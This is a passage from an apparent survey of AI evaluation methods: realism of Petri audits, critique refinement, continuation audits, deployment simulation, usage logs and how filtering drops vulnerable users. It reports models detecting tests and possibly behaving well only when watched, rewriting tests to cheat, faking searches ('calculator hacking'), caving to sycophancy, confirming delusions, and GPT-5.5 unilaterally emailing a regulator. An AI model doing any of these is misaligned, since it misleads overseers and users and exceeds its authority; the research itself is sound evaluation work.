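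The researchers audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 on coding tasks that included a test no correct program could pass, to see whether it would cheat by changing the tests after being told not to. Ordinary Petri audits had a win rate of 4.6% against 25 of the first author's own coding sessions. The rate rose to 32.8% when the auditor could copy real system prompts, tool definitions and program code.

The rate of cheating didn't change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about older, less realistic audits, at least for this model and this kind of cheating. It isn't strong evidence that realism never matters, because even the improved audits lost two in three comparisons. The researchers suggest that some models may change their behaviour only when they are almost certain that a conversation is real.

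Realistic tools helped less when the situation itself was suspicious. In an audit where the target learned that it would be shut down and could prevent this, the win rate stayed near zero even with real tools and code. Rewriting the seed in more detail raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real tools and code raised it to 19.3%.

### Real conversations that look like tests

Kissane and colleagues also compared real conversations with each other. Their mixed set contained ten coding sessions, ten WildChat conversations with harmful requests, and ten WildChat conversations in which the user was in an unusual or vulnerable situation. Sonnet 4.5 tended to rank the coding sessions as the most realistic, followed by the conversations with unusual or vulnerable users, and then those with harmful requests.

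This is the most direct evidence that realism judgements can penalize unusual users. It comes from a small set and from a judge rather than Petri's filter, although Sonnet 4.5 served as both in the same study. The bias was weaker when Gemini 3 Pro was the judge, so a builder could reduce it by choosing a different model or combining several.

Sonnet 4.5's suspicion may be reasonable, because testers send some odd requests far more often than real users do. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a test, and a certain odd request appears in one test in ten but only one real conversation in 10,000. Among ten million conversations, the request will appear in 1,000 tests and 999 real conversations. Receiving it should therefore raise a model's estimate of the chance that it is being tested from 0.1% to about 50%.

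Filtering the request out of audits removes that clue, but real people still send the request, and the model may still suspect that they are testing it. Some evaluation awareness is therefore part of how the model behaves with these users. Kissane and colleagues tested for this by giving Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 the opening messages of real harmful conversations from WildChat. The models mentioned that they might be in a test about 1% of the time, which is low but doesn't include any suspicion they didn't express.

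The same researchers tried to make simulated users more convincing by giving the auditor examples of messages from vulnerable WildChat users. In five audits for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the examples did not substantially improve realism. Real tools and code can go into an audit unchanged, but the auditor had to imitate these users from a page of examples.

### Critique refinement

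Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, replaced the single check with a competition between drafts. Their method, critique refinement, works as follows at each of the auditor's turns:

1. The auditor writes four drafts.
2. A copy of the target model criticises each draft and explains how to make it look more like real use.
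3. The auditor revises the draft, and another copy of the target picks whichever version looks more real. Each draft goes through two such rounds.
4. The four surviving drafts compete in pairs, and the winner goes into the audit.

The target model thus determines which drafts it will see by how realistic it judges them to be. This is the right standard for catching a model that behaves well only under observation, because the tester needs drafts the model won't recognize as a test. But it can leave some users out, since a model that judges vulnerable people to be unrealistic will tend to choose drafts without them.

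The method raised the realism win rate on all four targets:

| Target | Ordinary Petri audit | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The comparison transcripts were the same 20 WildChat conversations that Kissane and colleagues had used, presumably their ten harmful and ten vulnerable ones. Choosing such conversations is sensible because an audit then can't be identified by its oddness alone. But 20 conversations are very few to represent real use. Even a random sample of that size would have only an 18% chance of including a given type of user who accounts for 1% of conversations.

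Greater realism also changed what the audits tested. They became longer, more gradual and less overt, and they followed their seed instructions less closely. On GPT-5.5, the score for following the seed fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ahlqvist and colleagues traced this to GPT-5.5's advice to the auditor. Only about 9% of its critiques mentioned the purpose of the audit, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. The gains in realism persisted in audits that did follow their seeds, so departing from the seeds doesn't explain them.

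The new audits found some failures but missed others that ordinary audits had caught. In ordinary audits, Sonnet 4.6 often refused requests with an openly harmful purpose. In the more realistic ones, it went along with harm that arrived gradually within routine work, sometimes after noting the problem in its own reasoning. Both Claude models also abandoned a sound assessment after a single objection from a sympathetic user. A tester using only the less realistic audits would have missed these failures, which involve situations that ordinary users could easily be in.

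GPT-5.5's score for concerning behaviour moved in the opposite direction, falling in the realistic audits. In ordinary audits, much of its worrying behaviour consisted of drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, which it took when it had documents proving wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no human it could reach. The realistic audits never produced this combination. It is rare, but a model with many millions of users will presumably encounter it at some point. In terms of the covariance identity, selection for realism had a strong negative correlation with this model's failures.

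The researchers also used a similar amount of computing to run longer audits that explored several branches. The worst branch of each audit showed more concerning behaviour than critique refinement did, but looked far less realistic. The researchers recommend extra branches to testers who want to find as much bad behaviour as possible, and critique refinement to those who worry that a model is gaming the test.

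Their second technique runs the target inside the actual software that programmers use with it, such as Claude Code, so the system prompt and tool definitions are real. On coding audits, this raised Sonnet 4.6's realism win rate from 9% to 21%. Because such improvements leave the simulated user unchanged, they carry no risk of removing unusual users, which is a good reason to try them before filtering messages.

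### Continuation audits

An auditor can avoid inventing most of the conversation by starting from a real one. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions and cut each at a natural point. An auditor then continued the session for up to three exchanges, keeping the user's tone while steering towards a temptation. In one seed, the target's password fails and a colleague's password is in a nearby file. The next section covers replaying production conversations with a new model, which takes this approach further.

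The continued sessions were more realistic than audits made with earlier methods. Their realism win rate was 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the original sessions and 0.29 for audits built from scratch on the same seeds. The 900 audits contained no explicit statements from a model that it was in a test, and five cases of apparent uncertainty. However, the judge saw each transcript with its real beginning, so the close match doesn't prove that the simulated messages were convincing on their own. It shows that a few simulated turns don't make a real session much less realistic, which is what matters for evaluation awareness.

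A real beginning also preserves the user's own spelling, project and way of explaining things, although the selection of sessions can filter out some of this variety. Lim and Neo kept 716 of 5,851 sessions. They required English messages, a single coding tool and code written entirely by the AI agent, and excluded sessions in which other researchers had found the agent at odds with its user. The last rule keeps earlier misbehaviour out of the results, but it also removes users who had already had trouble with an agent, much as SearchArt's annotators kept only questions from satisfied users.

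The researchers took no more than four sessions per software project from the remaining 716. A random draw of 100 sessions would have included about 31 from a single project. This limit gives more weight to people outside the dominant group, as does WildBench's limit of one conversation per device.

Missed opportunities were a problem here too. The targets used the colleague's password in only 1 to 6 of every 100 audits, but in some of the others they never ran a command that would have revealed it. If the password was revealed in only 30 of 100 audits, six misuses would be a rate of 20% rather than 6%. Testers could report both figures if the judge recorded whether the password was revealed in each audit.

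### "Could be real" and "is common"

Human ratings of safety scenarios also tend to mix these two ideas. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) presents 904 scenarios that put models under pressure. Human reviewers screened the machine-written ones for realism. People then rated 100 scenarios from 1 to 5 on several qualities. Clarity had the highest average, at 4.35, followed by naturalness at 3.91, and plausibility had the lowest, at 3.86.

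Petrova and Burden defined plausibility as likelihood in real AI use, so a rater could reasonably give a low score to something that happens every day to a few people. They didn't treat the low scores as a fault. Some scenarios were deliberate attacks, and they call such edge cases essential for testing alignment. Given the spread of the scores, requiring an average plausibility of 4 would have removed roughly 60% of the scenarios.

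A realism filter should remove only scenarios that could not happen. The builder can account for rarity afterwards by giving rare scenarios less weight in the overall score, but only if the filter has kept them. Later work on generated personas tries to cover rare users deliberately, but the personas' messages would still have to pass the filter.

The case for filtering is stronger for audits than for chat logs, because a language model wrote the odd messages in an audit and most of their oddities are probably mistakes. Without a filter, a tester may measure how the tested model behaves when it detects that the user is simulated.

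Testers can check whether a particular filter helps or hurts an audit by saving the auditor's original draft along with the rewrite and running the audit with each. If the target behaves worse with the original and shows no sign of suspicion, the rewrite has probably hidden a failure. If the target behaves better with the original and writes that the user seems artificial, the filter has worked as intended.

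## What usage logs show and whom they leave out

Usage logs record what people sent before anyone judged whether it was clear, typical or plausible, so they are the natural standard for checking a filtered evaluation set. They also show how many people send rare requests. OpenAI now replays logged conversations with new models to forecast how those models will behave. But logs are also incomplete, because users and companies withhold many conversations from researchers.

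### Short conversations and greetings

WildChat, the source of WildBench's tasks, contains conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to publication. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that in a random sample of these conversations, about 67% had two user turns or fewer and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

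Evaluation builders treat short conversations in opposite ways. BenchBuilder accepts only single-turn conversations, while EXPECTBENCH's three-turn minimum would exclude about two-thirds of WildChat. Removing greetings matters much less. If a model fails in 2% of all conversations and never on a greeting, removing them raises its measured failure rate to only 2.06%.

The mix of subjects depends heavily on where a log comes from. *Clio* found that a large share of WildChat conversations asked for prompts to use with Midjourney, an image generator. LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, had more conversations that tested a model's limits. In Anthropic's consumer traffic, web and mobile app development accounted for over 10% of conversations. A benchmark can therefore match WildChat closely and still differ from what a particular company's customers ask.

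### How many users are in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the percentages of users who show signs of three kinds of crisis in a given week. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* uses that figure to convert these percentages into numbers of people.

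| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Adding the rows would give too high a total, because some people show signs of more than one problem. The suicide figures also include implicit signs for messages but not for users.

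These are possible signs rather than diagnoses, and OpenAI warns that the estimates may change substantially. It compares detecting them to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A detector that wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 2,000 would flag about 400,000 of ChatGPT's users by mistake. A detector that missed indirect language would fail to flag some affected users.

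The share of messages is much smaller than the share of users, presumably because people in crisis also write about other things. If users with signs of psychosis or mania write as much as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows those signs. Someone building an evaluation set would need a random sample of about 30,000 messages for a 95% chance of including at least one message with these signs.

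OpenAI therefore also tests its models on conversations chosen for their difficulty. The company acknowledges that such a set overstates the failure rate by design, and the set may also overstate improvement. An update to GPT-5 cut the share of unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations from 73% to 8%, a fall of 89%, while OpenAI estimated a fall of 65% in real traffic. For emotional reliance, the share fell by 94% on the difficult set and about 80% in traffic. The falls for suicide and self-harm were similar, at 61% on the difficult set and 65% in traffic.

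### Conversations that may distort a user's beliefs

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied the model's replies as well as the users. They had Claude models classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 to find those that could leave users with false beliefs, or with moral judgements or actions that didn't reflect their own values.

The researchers rated a conversation's potential to distort beliefs as severe if the model confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information, which happened in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the researchers estimate that about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs and about 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable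 user.

OpenAI found signs of illness in 0.07% of users, whereas Sharma and colleagues found that the model's replies posed a risk in 0.076% of conversations. The percentages are close, but the second doesn't confirm the first because they measure different things.

The risk varied by subject. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. A benchmark like Arena-Hard-Auto, which is mostly coding and debugging, therefore concentrates on conversations where this problem is rare.

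One group of severe cases closely resembles the newsreader example. Over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, the model treated ordinary events as proof of a conspiracy against the user, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to others. A team that looked for failures among complaints would miss many of these conversations. SearchArt's rule of keeping only questions from satisfied users might even favour them.

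Sharma and colleagues also filtered their data, first using a smaller model to remove conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. When they checked this step, they found that it had kept almost 90% of conversations with any moderate or severe problem, so the published rates are probably a little low.

### Logs from people who reported delusions

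*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on logs from 19 people who, by their own or their family's account, had suffered psychological harm from using a chatbot. The participants were found through a survey, a support group and journalists. Their logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of more than 20,000 messages per person.

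A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the majority view of human raters in 77.9% of the cases checked. It labelled 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking. A filter that removed only those messages would discard the ones a tester most needs, even though it would keep most of what these people wrote.

Limits on length would remove much more. WildBench's five-turn limit would exclude at least half of the conversations, because they had 14 or more messages, or about seven turns each for the user and the chatbot. The shorter half of the conversations held at most about 9% of all the messages. If each person used a single device, WildBench's rule of one conversation per device would keep at most 19 of the 4,761 conversations.

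Everyone in the study joined because of harm, so the logs can't show how often chatbots harm people. Moore and colleagues say their sample isn't representative. In terms of the covariance identity, acceptance and failure are positively correlated here, so failure rates will be higher in these logs than in general use.

The paper also reports one of those rates inconsistently. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in 33.3% of cases according to one part of the paper and 17% according to another. The lower figure may be the rate at which the chatbot discouraged violence (16.7%), rounded and reported by mistake.

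Some people are probably missing from this collection too. The researchers excluded logs in languages other than English and logs with no evidence of delusions. Unless a relative reports the harm, the person affected has to recognise it first, and someone who still believes in the newsreader's signals is unlikely to do so.

### How deployment simulation works

In June 2026 OpenAI described a way to test a new model on real conversations without first deciding which ones are interesting. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call it deployment simulation. It has five steps:

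1. Researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, using software as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A grading model with fixed instructions counts how often each listed kind occurs. This rate is the forecast.
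5. After release, the researchers grade real traffic in the same way and compare the rates.

The first step samples messages rather than conversations, so a long conversation is more likely to be sampled than a short one. The question about the newsreader's blue tie could become a test item, along with its two hours of explanation. The tablets message, with its spelling unchanged, and the request for the moths' minutes could also become test items.

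*DelusionEval* (2026) uses a similar method on a much smaller and deliberately unrepresentative set. It builds 677 test histories from the transcripts of 18 users who reported delusional spirals, then compares newer models' behaviour with the original chatbot's replies. The newer models still behaved in ways characteristic of such conversations.

Replaying conversations is harder when the model acts as an agent, because it may need files and websites that have since changed. Williams and colleagues addressed this by having a second model simulate the results of the new model's commands. They tested the approach on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the second model had the original session, the program code, records of past commands and read-only access to network services, a judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 49.5% of the time. Without these aids,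 the figure was 11.6%.

Replayed chats are also hard for a model to identify as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of items in each group of traditional tests. The real conversations it misclassified came largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Its mistakes therefore mainly involved fairly ordinary users, unlike those of the judge in Kissane and colleagues' study of coding audits.

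### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across GPT-5 models. They compared their forecasts with two alternatives. One was based on OpenAI's set of challenging prompts, which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other used the previous model's rate for each kind of misbehaviour.

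The challenging prompts cover only disallowed content, such as hate or extremism. The rate for one of these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model produced an unsafe reply to any of the extremism prompts, so they couldn't show a change.

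In the 14 cases with smaller changes, simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times. The advantage therefore appears only when changes are large, and a developer doesn't know before release which changes will be large.

The forecasts also give actual rates, with a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). A true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 7. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming no change from GPT-5.2, but they were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

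The table shows four categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. "Mental health" covers replies that mirror, reinforce or escalate delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. "Emotional reliance" covers replies that encourage harmful dependence on the model.

| | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
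| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

In calculator hacking, a model cheats by using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as forecast, the largest error for any category. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software rather than to changes in what users sent. They estimate that the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the software had matched perfectly.

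The other three rows matter more for unusual users, and in all of them GPT-5.2's rate would have been a better forecast than the simulated rate. Chance may explain part of the error for mental health, because 3.1 per 100,000 is only about six replies in a sample of 200,000. The error for emotional reliance is more worrying, because the forecast was slightly below the old rate and the real rate was two and a half times the old rate. This may be because the method regenerates a single reply, while attachment develops over many. But the researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in preliminary experiments.

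The mental health rate is also a poor measure of how well the model treats people with delusions. It can be low even if the model often fails them, because few messages come from people in that state. The rate was 5.2 per 100,000 replies, and OpenAI had earlier estimated that 10 in 100,000 messages show signs of psychosis or mania. The two figures come from different periods, models and definitions, so dividing one by the other wouldn't give a reliable failure rate. They still show why a developer should report failures among the relevant conversations as well as among all replies.

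### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private logs, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat could take their place. They regenerated the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. The resulting forecasts of misbehaviour rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour, compared with 50% for guessing.

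The result was respectable given that the conversations were two to three years old, but much weaker for misbehaviour connected with agent work, such as lying about tools. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated the analysis with five models, errors in those categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. WildChat's short conversations contain little of the work that leads to such failures.

The two researchers then had fifteen models from different companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, the audit program with an invented user. The two rankings of these eleven had a correlation of 0.973 and put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. The WildChat ranking barely changed with a different judge, but both judges were from OpenAI and might favour its models.

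The agreement is surprising because Petri's scenarios test for serious misbehaviour, such as deception or undermining human oversight, while most WildChat conversations are brief and ordinary. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. WildChat may reveal a general tendency to behave safely that carries over to high-stakes situations. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on common failures, such as invented facts or excessive compliance, in which case both tests measure general quality. They don't know which explanation is right.

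Release dates may also contribute. If newer models do better on both tests, the rankings will be similar even if the tests have little else in common. None of these explanations implies that either test covers rare users well.

### Conversations missing from the logs

OpenAI's study excluded users who don't allow the company to use their data to improve its models, as well as Temporary Chats, a mode that people can choose for individual conversations. It also excluded employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex, and traffic through the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. Conversations with file attachments were left out because of technical limitations.

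These exclusions may affect some people more than others, although nobody chose them to remove strange messages. A user who suspects that a newsreader is watching them has an obvious reason to opt out. Someone with little English might photograph a packet of tablets instead of describing it, and the photograph would exclude the conversation. Conversations from companionship or counselling products that other companies run through the API are missing altogether. The size of these effects is unknown.

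The check after release can't reveal the resulting bias, because it uses traffic that excludes the same conversations. Suppose 20% of conversations are missing, and the model reinforces delusions in 5 of every 100,000 replies in the rest. If the rate is four times as high in the missing conversations, the true overall rate is 8 per 100,000, but the forecast and the measured rate could both be 5.

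WildChat has a different gap, because its users knew that strangers could read what they wrote. Sheahan and Carroll expected that such volunteers might not represent more sensitive uses. The fairly good forecasts suggest that this and the age of the data reduced accuracy only moderately for most kinds of misbehaviour. But that comparison used OpenAI's traffic as the standard, so it can't show what is missing from both WildChat and that traffic.

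### Minimum group sizes in Clio

Privacy rules remove more conversations from the summaries that companies publish. Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, requires each group to contain a minimum number of conversations as well as accounts. Anthropic applies the same rule in a 2026 pilot that lets outside researchers study usage through the system. The published Clio results also leave out business customers, and a model deletes any group whose description contains private information, which Anthropic defines to include details that could identify a village of 100 people.

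These rules protect people's privacy. In a check of 5,000 conversations, about 10% contained private information before Clio processed them, and almost no private information remained in the final descriptions.

Clio is more likely to keep a rare use when the sample is larger. Suppose the minimum is 25 accounts, and researchers analyse one million conversations, each from a different person. A use that accounts for one conversation in 100,000 will appear about ten times, and Clio will discard the group. In a sample of ten million, it will appear about 100 times and meet the minimum. The rule works like the one in Natural Questions, which required several people to send the same query, except that Clio groups requests by meaning and so doesn't penalise a misspelling.

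Clio can also hide a rare use inside a larger group, because it assigns every conversation to a group and, according to its paper, the grouping may work poorly for rare topics. Clio would probably put the conversation about the moths' annual general meeting under humorous writing, with no sign that the piece was meant to be read at a funeral.

Odd wording disappears even earlier, because Clio groups short summaries rather than the messages. One WildChat user asked for a caption for a "sociel media post", and the summary corrected the spelling. The tablets message would likewise become a clear question about a missed dose. A benchmark builder who started from these summaries could learn that people ask about missed tablets, but not how they word the question.

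Anthropic doesn't apply the minimum sizes when it uses Clio to look for abuse, and it restricts those results to a few authorised staff. The company can therefore examine small groups that outside researchers can't. Even so, the paper says Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

### Failures too rare for a sample

Even a complete log wouldn't expose every failure, because researchers replay only a sample of it. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it there is about 10%. At 100 million conversations a day, the failure would happen about ten times daily.

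The limit for useful measurement is much higher than one in 10 million. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The threshold is higher still for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed in advance. The researchers assumed that their audit would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times, so with about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations they could rule out only new kinds more common than about one in 35,000.

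A small group of users adds to the overall failure rate in proportion to how common their messages are multiplied by how often the model fails on them. If one message in 100,000 comes from people who believe that a newsreader is addressing them, and the model mishandles half of those messages, these failures occur in one message in 200,000. A model could therefore fail these people half the time, and the resulting rate would still be at the limit of what the simulation can measure. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to cause trouble and correcting for this afterwards. A later section covers this kind of design.

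## How models perform on the requests that filters remove

The covariance identity implies that a filter makes a model look safer only if the model fails more often on the requests the filter removes than on those it keeps. Researchers have tested whether models do so for several kinds of request, usually by altering tidy requests and measuring how much worse models perform. Most find a gap, ranging from about one percentage point to more than 60, and some of the gaps are smaller in newer models.

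### Changed proportions and new inputs

Filtering an evaluation set does not change the model, so it can only hide failures that have another cause. One possible cause is that people's requests differ from the model's training data.

Researchers who study distribution shift distinguish a change in the proportions of existing groups from the arrival of new kinds of input. If 1% of a model's training conversations were in second-language English but its users write 5% of their messages that way, only the proportion has changed, which researchers call a subpopulation shift. If none of the training conversations were in second-language English, those messages are a new kind of input. Evaluators can correct a test for changed proportions by reweighting its results, but they can't do this for a group that nobody has measured.

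WILDS, a collection of ten datasets that Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, made both kinds of shift a standard subject of testing. In one dataset, a model must recognise tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that supplied none of the training slides. In another, it predicts star ratings from Amazon reviews and is scored on its accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile of accuracy, so it can't raise its score by improving only on reviewers whose ratings it already predicts well.

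The distinction is harder to apply to chatbots, because they are trained on much of the public web and outsiders can seldom check what the training text contained. Most studies of chatbots therefore measure how performance changes when a request becomes less tidy, without trying to determine what is new to the model.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

Coherence filters often remove requests that leave out details. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when those details arrive later. They split 600 complete requests from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one maths problem, a simulated user first asks only how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add how many snowballs Jay can make in an hour, how many Jay wants, and how quickly they melt.

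All 15 models did worse on average when the request came in pieces over several messages, losing an average of 39% of their original score. The wording wasn't the main cause, since models kept 95.1% of their original score when the researchers listed the same pieces in one message, although three small models kept only 86% to 92%.

The table shows success rates with the complete request, followed by the rates with the same request in pieces.

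| | Writing code | Querying a database | Calling software tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% → 61.3% | 93.6% → 42.3% | 96.1% → 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6% → 72.6% | 93.0% → 46.0% | 94.7% → 62.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0% → 65.6% | 93.9% → 34.9% | 95.4% → 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4% → 68.1% | 97.3% → 43.8% | 97.8% → 36.3% |

These results are relevant to benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, whose screeners removed unclear problem descriptions. The coding tasks here are much smaller than SWE-bench's, but the results show that a model's score on complete requests is a poor predictor of how well it performs when a programmer explains the job bit by bit.

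The test was generous in letting a model attempt an answer after every message and ending the conversation as soon as one was right. The user had also always revealed everything the model needed by the end, which real users often don't do. But the test was harsh in giving models exactly one detail per message, since few people write that way. Laban and colleagues checked whether this mattered with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and found that both were already much less reliable when a request was split into just two pieces.

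Models kept most of their underlying ability. Over ten runs of each request, their best results fell by 16%, but the gap between their best and worst results more than doubled. They tended to guess missing details, answer too early and then stick with that answer. Repeating everything the user had said so far in each new message raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 65.3% on four of the tasks, still far below the 93.0% it reached with complete requests.

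### How far newer models have closed the gap

According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test with newer models and found that the average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 627 requests from the same benchmark. The average loss was 13.7 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Luna's loss was about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's under the same conditions. The difference between Luna's loss and the average of about 28 points that GPT-4o lost in the original results is larger, but much of it comes from changes in the test, since GPT-4o lost only 19 points in the newer study.

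The gap was largest on database queries and tool calls and smallest on summaries. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete requests but didn't have the smallest gap, so you can't use a benchmark of complete requests to tell which model's score drops least on incomplete ones.

To look for the cause, Li and colleagues also replayed finished conversations with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by "Acknowledged", which removed any early guesses. On tasks that a model could only pass or fail, this turned 51% of failures into successes but 15% of successes into failures. The average score across all tasks rose by only 2.7 points. A model's premature answers therefore explain some of the loss, but deleting them doesn't fix the problem in general.

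Training may work better. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to wait for the whole request and then answer as if it had come in one message. This raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 44.7% to 71.7% on requests sent in pieces. The researchers call the gap "largely closeable", which may be true when the missing details eventually arrive. But someone who writes "Forgeted tablet morning, now take two?" may have said everything they can, and a model that waits for more won't help them.

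### Follow-up questions

Laban and colleagues used simulated users, but scores drop similarly on real follow-up questions. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) is a set of medical conversations that real patients started. An AI judge gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 75.2 on the opening questions and 59.0 on the first follow-ups. GPT-4o's score fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Claude Haiku's score fell furthest, from 72.3 to 47.3 by the second follow-up.

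The drop may have occurred because follow-up questions are harder, rather than because the models lost track of the conversation. Either way, a benchmark that used only the first message of each conversation would miss how much GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o shrank, from 17.0 points on opening questions to 8.8 on second follow-ups.

Other researchers have found smaller losses. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of models that use software tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups, while GPT-5.4-mini started lower and lost only 2.1 points. The researchers warn that their judge didn't see what the model had looked up for earlier requests, so it may have marked down some sound answers. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that letting models look up documents improved their answers, but they still did worse on average when a request was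 split into pieces. In a single case, on questions that take three steps to answer, models did better with split requests than with complete ones.

These conversations are all shorter than the two-hour discussion of the newsreader's tie. They suggest that keeping only opening messages removes requests that models handle worse, even when the users are in an ordinary state.

### Typing errors and tone in patients' messages

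A message can also be complete but oddly written. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered about 200 patients' messages in nine ways that shouldn't affect medical advice. The changes included typing errors, extra spaces, all lower-case letters, anxious or uncertain wording, and "colorful" wording that made the patient sound more dramatic. Four models, including GPT-4 and one built for medicine, then advised whether each patient should manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral.

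Models sometimes change their advice when someone sends the same message twice, so the researchers subtracted that background rate. After this subtraction, advice on whether patients could manage at home changed 12.9 percentage points more often with colourful wording, 7.0 with typing errors, 6.4 with extra spaces and 6.0 with lower-case letters. Colourful wording also made models 5.9 points more likely to tell patients who needed care that they could manage at home, while typing errors increased this error by only 1.8 points.

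Overall accuracy on these messages, however, didn't change, presumably because the altered wording also corrected some cases in which the model had recommended too much care. A benchmark that counted both errors equally would show no gap, although wrongly sending a patient home is usually the more dangerous mistake. When the question was whether to see a clinician, most alterations also led to more wrong advice for female patients than for male ones.

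In a separate test with longer exam-style cases, models made fewer correct diagnoses after every alteration. The loss was about 7% on average and between 5% and 9% for nearly every combination of alteration and conversation format. These similar losses are a reason for caution, because it is hard to see why capital letters, typing errors and a change of gender should all reduce accuracy by about the same amount. Gourabathina and colleagues say that their results show brittleness rather than a reliable effect of any particular change.

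### The same test with doctors

Some alterations may have changed a message's medical meaning. For example, a patient who sounds more frightened might need to be seen sooner. In a follow-up study, *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore gave original and altered messages to ten doctors as well as five models. No doctor saw two versions of the same case.

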